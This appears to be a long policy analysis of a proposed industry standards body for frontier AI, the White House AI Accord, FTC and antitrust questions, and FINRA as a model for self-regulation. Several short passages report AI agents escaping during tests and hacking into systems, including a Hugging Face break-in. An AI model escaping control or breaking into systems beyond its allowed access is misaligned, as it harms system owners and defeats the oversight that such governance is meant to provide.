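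The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down and to coordinate on testing and audits. Hassabis endorsed the essay and linked it to his own July proposal for a body like FINRA. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

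The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but the draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections.

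If this account is right, the White House withheld supervision of SAFA after lobbying by other technology companies, and SAFA's three founders did not set out to escape it. That weakens the accusation that they designed SAFA to keep the government out. They could still benefit, because a legislature that eventually takes up the subject will probably start from existing standards, which SAFA's founders would have written.

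OpenAI has confirmed only part of the story. It said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* adds that OpenAI traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, identifies Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as the executive who confirmed the talks. Unnamed people who spoke to The Information are the source for SAFA's name, functions and timetable, the candidates to lead it and the absence of government oversight. Stan notes that her own outlet, The Next Web, did not verify the report.

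The difference matters because OpenAI's public position still includes a role for government. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Lehane also called on the US government to set formal safety standards and establish a regulatory body. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI supports a stronger CAISI and Appia, an effort meant to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply. OpenAI supports at least three sources of standards. They could complement one another, but if they overlap, a developer may be able to choose the easiest.

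### What SAFA would do

According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how laboratories must carry out their existing promises, and set qualifications for independent auditors.

The work on existing promises may be the most useful, because many of them are too vague to check. If a laboratory has promised to test its models for biological dangers, for example, a testable standard would have to specify which abilities to test, how hard the testers must try to draw them out, whether they may remove the model's safeguards, and what result should delay a release. An auditor could then find that a company had failed to meet the standard. But if the companies that made the promises also write the standard, they may settle on what all three already do. That would still bring a careless newcomer up to their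 level, but it wouldn't require the founders to do anything more.

Incident rules raise a similar problem. They would need to define an incident, set a reporting deadline and specify who receives the report. A rule that covered only harm to customers might miss an agent that escaped during a test and did no damage, although other laboratories could learn a good deal from the near miss. No account of the plan establishes whether SAFA would pass these reports to the government or publish them.

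SAFA would also influence who may examine its founders, because it would set the qualifications for auditors. Someone has to set them, since an audit by an incompetent firm is worthless, and the laboratories can recognize competence. However, a demanding auditor could fail to qualify for reasons that outsiders cannot judge. An independent board and a right of appeal would reduce this risk, but nobody has reported that SAFA will have either.

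The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and science adviser. One is Sriram Krishnan, who was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI from January 2025 to June 2026 and before that a general partner at the venture capital firm a16z. The companies have approached him about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界. ETV Bharat reports that the companies have also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The group has also discussed Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture investor. For science adviser, it considered Beth Barnes, the founder of the testing organization METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. 李 cautions that the group had not contacted some of these people and that some may no longer be under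 consideration.

Leaders drawn from several administrations might help SAFA survive a change of president, but they would not make it independent of the laboratories. Christiano sits on the board of the foundation behind one of the founders. METR would presumably want SAFA's approval as an evaluator, so Barnes would need to stay out of that decision. Krishnan would move within months from advising the government on AI to running the industry's own authority. These ties do not disqualify them, since most experts have similar ones, but SAFA would need rules on recusal and shareholdings before it appointed anyone.

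The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex models and wanted SAFA to run additional tests. They had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. A second set of tests could catch dangers that CAISI misses. But CAISI depends on the laboratories for access, and the laboratories would have less reason to give it their time and models once they had a testing body of their own.

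Membership was also unsettled. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and the working group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round. SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough, though a company that never joined would have no duty to comply. Stan writes that SAFA's enforcement powers remain unspecified. A private body can expel a member, refuse to certify its model or publish a finding against it. Any of these would hurt the member if customers, insurers or governments relied on SAFA's approval, but until they do, a member could leave.

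As of early December 2026, the three companies had not announced a launch. On December 2, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a self-regulator modeled on FINRA among the ideas under discussion.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has done

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have a joint safety organization, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. At the launch, the forum's *Our purpose* described the organization as "one vehicle for cross-organizational discussions and actions on AI safety" and promised an advisory board.

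The Forum has mostly paid for research and helped its members exchange information. Its founding companies and several philanthropies set up an AI Safety Fund to pay for independent research and standardized outside evaluations. Longterm Wiki, an unsigned reference site and so a weak source, puts the fund at more than $10 million, about one year of CAISI's reported budget. The Forum's members also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, pledging to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities.

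These are useful contributions, and the published frameworks let outsiders compare a company's behavior with what it published. But the Forum does not certify models or punish members that neglect their frameworks. SAFA would go further by defining compliance and deciding who is qualified to check it. It would also start with fewer companies, because Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are not in the group planning it.

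According to 李, one person who had worked with the Forum thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organizations to answer public worry, which may not solve the problem. The Forum's record gives this view some support. The Forum already included the leading developers, and if it had produced testable standards and qualified auditors, SAFA would have much less to do.

### What the Accord commits companies to

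The Accord's formal subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes much of the text, which describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company puts "robust internal controls" in place to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
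2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether those safeguards are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole process, receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor, and sees that the company corrects what they find.

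This promise also covers training, which improves on Hassabis's 30-day review. A company that kept the promise would have been watching its agents during a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The text specifically mentions hacking, which suggests that the summer's incidents influenced it.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. President Trump also signed. Zuckerberg and Huang signed even though they had helped to stall the federal regulator. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and executives from the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

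They may have found the Accord easier to accept because it leaves each company in charge of itself, stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is close to the position of Zuckerberg, who, according to ETV Bharat, had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. The Accord could therefore either lead to SAFA or become a substitute for it.

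The Accord has no enforcement clause. It sets no penalty and gives no agency the power to inspect a company or hold back a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but it doesn't commit anyone to support such a law.

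President Biden had obtained similar pledges in 2023. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), companies promised internal and external security testing before release. The new Accord gives more attention to how a company should organize its oversight, but it still relies on voluntary promises, even after several break-ins in the intervening three years. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), points out that many developers already had internal safety teams.

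On December 3, administration officials met the signatories and announced dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for their controls by December 31. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and each would "aim" to have its board committee meet by the same date. The dates make it easier to check whether a company has done what it agreed to, such as hiring an auditor. But the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, and the phrase "internal standards" suggests that each company might write its own.

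### The FTC and the Super Intelligence Force

A public promise can have legal consequences even if it contains no penalty. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must generally show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. A clear example would be a developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, therefore argues that by making the commitments public, the companies may have given the FTC a way to punish any breach. The idea dates back at least to the earlier round of pledges. Wheeler (2023), in *Supreme Court's Major Questions Doctrine and AI Regulation*, described the FTC as responsible for enforcing those pledges.

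This sanction has limits. The FTC would have trouble proving that a company's controls were not "robust", because the Accord does not define the word. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under Section 5. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. A company also could not break the promise if it had never signed the Accord or had already announced its withdrawal. The December dates would be easier to enforce, because they are specific enough for the FTC to prove that a company missed them.

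The FTC can also act against a practice as unfair, even if the company made no promise about it. It must show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden, writes in *Slippery slop* that consumer protection, product liability and negligence law already apply to AI companies, and that several judges have let lawsuits based on these laws continue past their initial stage. The Accord may give a lawyer useful evidence of what careful companies do, but companies had legal duties before they signed it.

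An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, the day after the signing, that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation had been under way for weeks, so a broken Accord promise cannot have prompted it. But it shows that the FTC was willing to examine the industry's conduct without waiting for a new law.

Whether the FTC would act against a signatory also depends on the president. *Trump v. Slaughter*, which arose from his dismissal of an FTC commissioner, let him remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. On October 4 Trump announced an interagency group on AI policy called the Super Intelligence Force, and Crowell & Moring lists the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as one of the group's four leaders. The others are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Emil Michael, the chief technology officer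 of the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office.

The Force is to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Its announced duties include neither licensing nor testing, so they fall short of a regulator's powers. The report would be due around the start of February 2027, just after the Accord's January deadline, and the Force could use it to name publicly the companies that had met the deadline. But Trump also gave the Force the aim of keeping America ahead in AI, which could make it reluctant to embarrass the companies he is relying on to do so. Trump separately said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name members or explain how it would work.

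### The charge that this is a cartel

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He does not oppose rules, but wrote in a September blog post quoted by CNA that the disagreement is about who drafts them, who may take part and whom they protect. Cohere competes with SAFA's founders, so it has an interest in the outcome, as they do.

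Shared standards can hurt small developers in several ways. Audits and safety staff have fixed costs that a company with billions in revenue can bear more easily. A large customer may start to demand SAFA's approval, which would make a voluntary standard compulsory in practice. Standards can also depend on a way of working that a smaller competitor does not share. For example, a company that keeps its model on its own servers can comply with a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Such a rule may have a good safety reason, but it would also remove a competitor.

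The laboratories answer in part that the rules would apply only at the frontier. Hassabis would exempt models below it, and SAFA's planners reportedly expect to leave out many open-source developers at first. The exemption would spare most small companies the cost. It does not answer Gomez's question about who writes the rules, because a small developer that catches up would come under standards it had no part in drafting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more basic argument at a conference, where, according to CNA, he said the industry should coordinate so that companies have enough time to develop AI safely. The argument is serious, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, but this kind of coordination also worries antitrust lawyers.

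On September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in federal court in California. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to slow development and thereby reduced the value of their subscriptions. Their main evidence is that the leaders of the other three companies publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, notes that the plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company deciding to do so by itself.

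Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the plaintiffs will first have to show there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct is not enough, even when competitors know what the others are doing. Public praise for an essay may not be enough either, particularly if the essay proposes steps nobody has taken yet. It would be easier to prove an agreement from a signed plan for a joint body.

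Competitors may set standards together if the process is fair. Courts usually judge their work under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote at its annual meeting against a proposal to approve rival plastic conduit. The proposal lost by four votes. Although many governments routinely adopted the association's code as law, the Supreme Court refused to treat the scheme as protected lobbying of government. SAFA's founders would face the same antitrust risk if they used its procedures to keep out a competitor's open-weight model without a sound technical reason.

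An agreement to slow down is harder to defend than a shared test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the defense assumed that competition itself was unreasonable. The subscribers argue in their complaint, much as the Court did, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". AI developers could answer that their concern is preventing accidents that harm people outside the market, rather than the quality of what a customer buys. But the engineers also claimed to protect public safety, so this answer may not persuade a court.

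The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards organizations some antitrust protection. Courts apply the rule of reason to an organization's standard-setting, and an organization that notifies the government can limit its liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, it must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The protection does not extend to the companies that take part in the organization. A SAFA that three laboratories controlled would probably not qualify, so the founders have a legal as well as a political reason to give competitors and public representatives a real vote.

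Amodei recognized the problem in his essay and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which he thought could take place without the government. The Justice Department can tell companies by letter that it does not intend to sue over a particular plan, but the letter does not bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers. Immunity would need a basis in statute. Congress could pass a new exemption, or the president could use the Defense Production Act, which includes an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements that meet its conditions. Khan opposes any exemption and regards the idea as part of a plan to let AI companies police themselves. The Accord contains no exemption, but it calls for regular meetings on standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns of their own.

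The risk is lower for much of what SAFA reportedly intends to do. Laboratories can share a method for testing cyberattacks, or warn each other about an escaped agent, without discussing prices or release dates. Wheeler and Levin argued in *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) that regulators should encourage this kind of cooperation without allowing anticompetitive alliances. They proposed a supervised process for writing standards, a market that rewards companies for exceeding them, and continuing oversight of compliance.

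### Whether promises are enough

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks that a body like SAFA cannot do the job by itself. His 2026 article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, is about how to make laboratories' decisions serve the public interest. In a 2024 Brookings article, he and Blair Levin warned that without enforceable standards that apply to everyone, some companies would cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to suffer the consequences. SAFA could write uniform standards, but as planned it could not impose them on companies that did not join, which may be the ones most likely to cut corners.

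Khan draws on experience with social media, where Meta began setting up its own oversight initiatives around 2018. She believes these served more to hold off the government than to change the company, and she writes that jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Her example shows why internal controls and a board committee are not reassuring if the public cannot see what they find. It does not prove that a joint body would fail, because it concerns only one company, and SAFA's members would have some reason to expose one another. Khan wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies.

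The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argues that the industry welcomes regulation only if it has designed the rules. It cites Altman's remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The charge is a little too sweeping, since all three of SAFA's founders have asked for some form of government oversight and two of them have held back their own work. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI renewed their calls for tighter rules on November 30 and cited their companies' voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models. The pauses show that a laboratory can restrain itself, though it might not do so if a competitor were about to overtake it.

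An adviser to the nuclear industry's self-regulator is more hopeful about the model in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). He wrote that companies in other industries police themselves partly because they fear stricter rules if they fail, but that the American government may no longer be able to make that threat credible in AI. SAFA's history supports him. The White House asked the companies to agree among themselves after its own plan had stalled, so they had little reason to expect a tougher regulator if they failed to agree.

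The Cato Institute defends the Accord, arguing that a flexible promise can adapt to a technology that changes faster than regulations do. A company must show that its methods for reducing risk are sound, and a specialist auditor then examines the claim, possibly before any harm occurs. The company can choose its auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If something does go wrong, the audit record could help a court distinguish recklessness from an unforeseeable accident. This last benefit is considerable, but it depends on the quality of the record, and a company free to choose its auditor can choose a lenient one.

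Cato's support has limits. A new laboratory could ignore the Accord, and smaller companies had no part in the talks where large ones settled terms that courts might later treat as the industry's standard of care. Cato is especially worried about the government's role, because the Accord lists the companies' duties but not the state's powers. A favorable audit might not protect a company from a lawsuit, and the administration could still use export controls to shut down the company's model, as it did with Anthropic's in June. Cato fears that this leaves the executive free to punish companies with little justification.

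Ramzanali and Lenhart share the worry about informal presidential power but reach the opposite conclusion about regulation. They describe the government's reliance on old laws and improvised measures as "regulatory debt", which grows the longer Congress puts off a proper statute. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data. The agency would have a much larger job than SAFA, and creating it would require Congress to act. The laboratories planned their own body because Washington had not acted.

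## FINRA, the financial self-regulator the plans copy

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that regulates American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities such as stocks and bonds for customers or for themselves. The AI plans copy its model of industry funding, but FINRA's authority comes from a statute and from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can rewrite its rules and reverse its penalties.

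### From a voluntary body to compulsory membership

FINRA's earliest predecessor somewhat resembled SAFA. A 1933 New Deal law let trade groups draft codes of fair competition for the president to approve, and the investment bankers wrote one. The Supreme Court struck down that system in *Schechter Poultry* (1935). The bankers kept a voluntary organization going, but it had no authority over firms that stayed out.

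In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let associations of securities dealers register with the SEC and discipline their own members under its supervision. The SEC had too few people to police thousands of small dealers itself. Its chairman, William O. Douglas, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" while the industry did the daily work.

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. Dealers did not have to join, but members could deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another, so staying out was expensive. Congress did not make membership compulsory for most broker-dealers until 1983. In 2007 the NASD took over supervision of the New York Stock Exchange's member firms and became FINRA.

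Hassabis can cite this history in support of a scheme that starts as voluntary and later becomes compulsory. But that change took 45 years, and SAFA would start without the public supervisor and the power to penalize firms that didn't join, both of which the NASD had from the beginning.

### Money, staff and the board

FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered people. Its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects $1.62 billion in income for 2026 and $1.22 billion in operating expenses, more than a hundred times CAISI's reported budget. About two-thirds of the income comes from regulatory fees, which depend on a firm's revenue, trading volume and number of registered representatives. Another quarter comes from fees for services such as registration and qualification exams. Most of the rest comes from exchanges and other regulators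 that hire FINRA to work for them.

To change its fees, FINRA must get its board's approval and then file the change with the SEC, which publishes the filing for comment. The board approved the latest round of increases in March 2024. FINRA (2024) announced the formal filing that November and put off most of the increase until 2026.

FINRA treats fines separately from its other income, because a regulator that depended on them would have a reason to find violations. It imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. FINRA budgets for no income from fines and doesn't consider them when setting pay, and the board or its finance committee must approve every use of the money.

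FINRA collected more than it needed in 2024 and 2025 and returned $150 million to its members. It also cut its budgeted staff from 4,382 in 2025 to 3,812 in 2026, partly through buyouts, which it describes as a way to work more efficiently. That may be right, but investors might have preferred that FINRA spend the surplus on examiners instead of returning it to their brokers. Industry funding lets a regulator hire well, but it does not guarantee that the regulator will spend the money on policing.

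A full FINRA board has 22 governors: the chief executive, 11 public governors and ten industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Public governors always outnumber industry governors, but Nguyen and colleagues report a remaining worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

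### How a rule becomes binding

With few exceptions, a FINRA rule needs the SEC's approval. Rule 4111, which deals with firms that have unusually bad records, shows the steps. FINRA published a draft for comment in May 2019. Under the draft, FINRA would count events such as customer complaints, penalties and dismissals at each firm and compare the totals with those of firms of similar size. It could then order the worst firms to set aside money that they could not freely withdraw. This would give a firm a reason to improve and leave money for customers who won claims against it.

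After the comments, the board approved a version and FINRA filed it with the SEC in November 2020. The SEC published the filing, took comments of its own and opened a further proceeding to decide whether to approve the rule. FINRA amended the rule in response. The SEC approved it on July 30, 2021, and it took effect on January 1, 2022.

The process took more than two and a half years and gave the firms, their critics and a public agency a chance to change the text. Hassabis thinks AI tests may need revision every quarter. A self-regulator for AI could hardly put every new test through such a process, so its statute would have to separate lasting rules, which need full review, from technical tests that the self-regulator could change quickly and the agency could check afterward.

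### How FINRA punishes

In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations, scheduled by risk, and worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by specific concerns. It barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235. It also suspended four firms and expelled one. It ordered $17.1 million in restitution and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

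InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports a law firm's count of 431 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 552 the year before. Cases have fallen steadily for a decade. The decline could mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is looking less hard for misconduct, and the count alone doesn't show which.

A contested case starts before a hearing panel, which usually consists of a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people from the industry. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. A firm or broker that loses there can go to the SEC and then to a federal court of appeals.

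In 2006 John Saad, an Atlanta broker, billed his employer for a business trip to Memphis that he had not taken and forged receipts to support the claim. A FINRA panel barred him from the industry for life, and the council and the SEC upheld the bar. Saad appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which sent the case back in 2013 because the SEC had not properly considered facts in his favor. The court sent it back again in 2017, after a Supreme Court decision raised the question of whether such a bar was a punishment or a way to protect investors. The SEC upheld the bar again, and the court agreed in 2020.

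Saad lost, but outside judges twice made the regulator justify its decision. No court could do that for a laboratory challenging a ruling by a purely private body. The case took 14 years from the false claim to the last ruling. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such an appeal ended, so a developer whose release an AI regulator had blocked would need a decision within days or weeks.

### Madoff, Stanford and the brokers who offend again

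FINRA's worst failures involved two frauds in which it or its predecessor, the NASD, had supervised a broker-dealer. In December 2008 Bernard Madoff, who had served on the NASD's board, admitted that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. In February 2009 the SEC accused Allen Stanford of using false promises to sell about $8 billion in certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua.

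A committee of FINRA's board reviewed FINRA's examinations of both firms and published a critical report in October 2009. It found that at least five sources had given the NASD credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 that Stanford's certificates might be a fraud. The NASD's staff hesitated partly because certificates from a foreign bank might not count as securities, which would put them outside its authority. Madoff ran his fraud through the advisory side of his business, and FINRA had no power over investment advisers, but its examiners had come across facts that deserved further questions. The committee recommended better handling of tips, more training in detecting fraud and wider legal authority.

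Public supervision also failed to protect Madoff's investors. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992 but never investigated him competently. The public supervision that Google's plan relies on as a second layer can therefore miss the same problems as the first, particularly if each regulator assumes that someone else is responsible for them.

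The best evidence on ordinary misconduct comes from "The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct" (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru. They used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, to follow about 1.2 million advisers registered at some time between 2005 and 2015. They counted six kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including customer settlements, regulatory penalties and dismissals after allegations. They compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year to separate an adviser's own record from the effects of the workplace.

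About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 percent did. Roughly a third of advisers with a record were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offense, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more offenders.

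Judging by these numbers, FINRA seems to have let too many known offenders continue, and Rule 4111 was partly a response to that problem. But the study cannot show that a government agency would have done better, because it had no similar industry under direct public regulation for comparison. Also, a settlement does not always prove wrongdoing, and some wrongdoing never reaches the database. To FINRA's credit, the data were public. Google's plan would keep audit reports confidential, so nobody could carry out a similar study of AI developers.

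### How much public power a private body may hold

The Constitution gives federal power to Congress, the president and the courts. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help exercise that power only if it stays subordinate to a public agency. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set terms for their competitors. Congress then gave a federal commission final authority over prices, and the Court upheld the revised scheme in 1940.

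The Court applied the same idea in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies to subsidize service for poor and rural customers, and a private company prepares the financial estimates used to set the charge. The Court viewed the company as "just doing arithmetic" and allowed the arrangement because the FCC approved the company's budget, could review and change its figures, and kept the final decision.

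FINRA also disciplines its members. In 2022 it sanctioned Alpine Securities, a broker-dealer it accused of charging customers unreasonable fees, and ordered it to stop. FINRA later concluded that Alpine had disobeyed and began a fast proceeding to expel it. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* reports that in November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA could not expel Alpine this way before the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had run out. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that virtually every securities firm must belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts a firm out of the industry, and a later victory at the SEC may come too late to save it.

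This preliminary ruling left most of FINRA's powers alone. Judge Justin Walker would have gone further. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) quotes his view that FINRA is likely a private entity using significant executive authority and so "subverts the constitutional design". The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025. In April 2026 federal trial judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's case. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, she ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts and held that it is a private body, so the president need not appoint its officers. She said she had no jurisdiction over the remaining count, in which Alpine claimed a right to a jury. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports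 that the firm will appeal.

Courts have not settled whether FINRA can impose penalties without a jury trial. Eric Smith, who owned most of a financial company, argued that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled against him in 2026 but raised doubts about penalties without a jury trial, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). Corso's *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court received a petition in October challenging FINRA's power to impose fines through its own hearings. If the challengers win, FINRA might still write rules and examine firms but have to go to court to collect a contested fine.

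Judges have disagreed most sharply over the regulator for horse racing. In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body under the FTC. The law largely copied the Maloney Act but left out the agency's power to change the private body's rules. When the authority issued rules on horseshoes, the FTC told objectors that it could not question the authority's judgment. The Fifth Circuit struck the law down in 2022, and Congress added that power within weeks.

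Courts still disagree about the authority's enforcement powers. In one case, its investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance in a veterinarian's trailer. The authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months, although officials accepted that he had forgotten the buckets were there. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty and the FTC declined to review it. The Fifth Circuit held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) that review of the penalty comes too late, because by then a private body has already investigated, searched and charged someone without the FTC's consent. The authority can also sue in federal court, where the FTC has no say.

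In *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025), the Sixth Circuit upheld the same law. The challengers had asked the court to strike down the whole system, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully. The court found that they had not, because the FTC can suspend a penalty, review it afresh and write rules about how the authority enforces the law. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) predicts that the conflict will return to the Supreme Court.

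Even the Fifth Circuit thought FINRA's position was stronger than the racing authority's, though it gave no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional. It pointed out that the SEC can investigate violations and bring lawsuits itself, take enforcement away from FINRA, remove its governors for cause or end its role. A law creating FARO would be much safer in court if it gave the supervising agency all of these powers. It should also require the agency's approval before an order to block a model took effect, at least where delaying the model could ruin the company. Requiring approval would sacrifice some of the speed that makes a private body attractive.

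SAFA avoids the problem as long as it uses no public power. Its members would consent to its rules, and it could not punish anyone else. If Congress later required SAFA's approval to sell a model, the doctrine would apply, and SAFA would need a supervisor, which it is designed to work without.

### What FARO keeps and SAFA lacks

| FINRA | FARO | SAFA, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|
| The law makes most broker-dealers join. | Developing a frontier model makes a company a member. Hassabis's version starts as voluntary. | Companies choose whether to join. |
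| The SEC approves nearly all rules and can change them. | A federal agency supervises, and Google's precedents include a government veto. | The companies write the standards without government oversight. |
| Appeals go to an internal council, the SEC and the courts. | Neither Google nor Hassabis describes an appeal. | No report describes an appeal. |
| Expulsion puts a firm out of the industry. | Google wants enforcement powers but names no penalties. Hassabis would eventually keep a model that fails off the US market. | A company that left or lost its membership could keep selling. |
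| Public governors outnumber industry governors. | Both kinds sit on Google's board, in no stated ratio. | The founders have not announced a board. |

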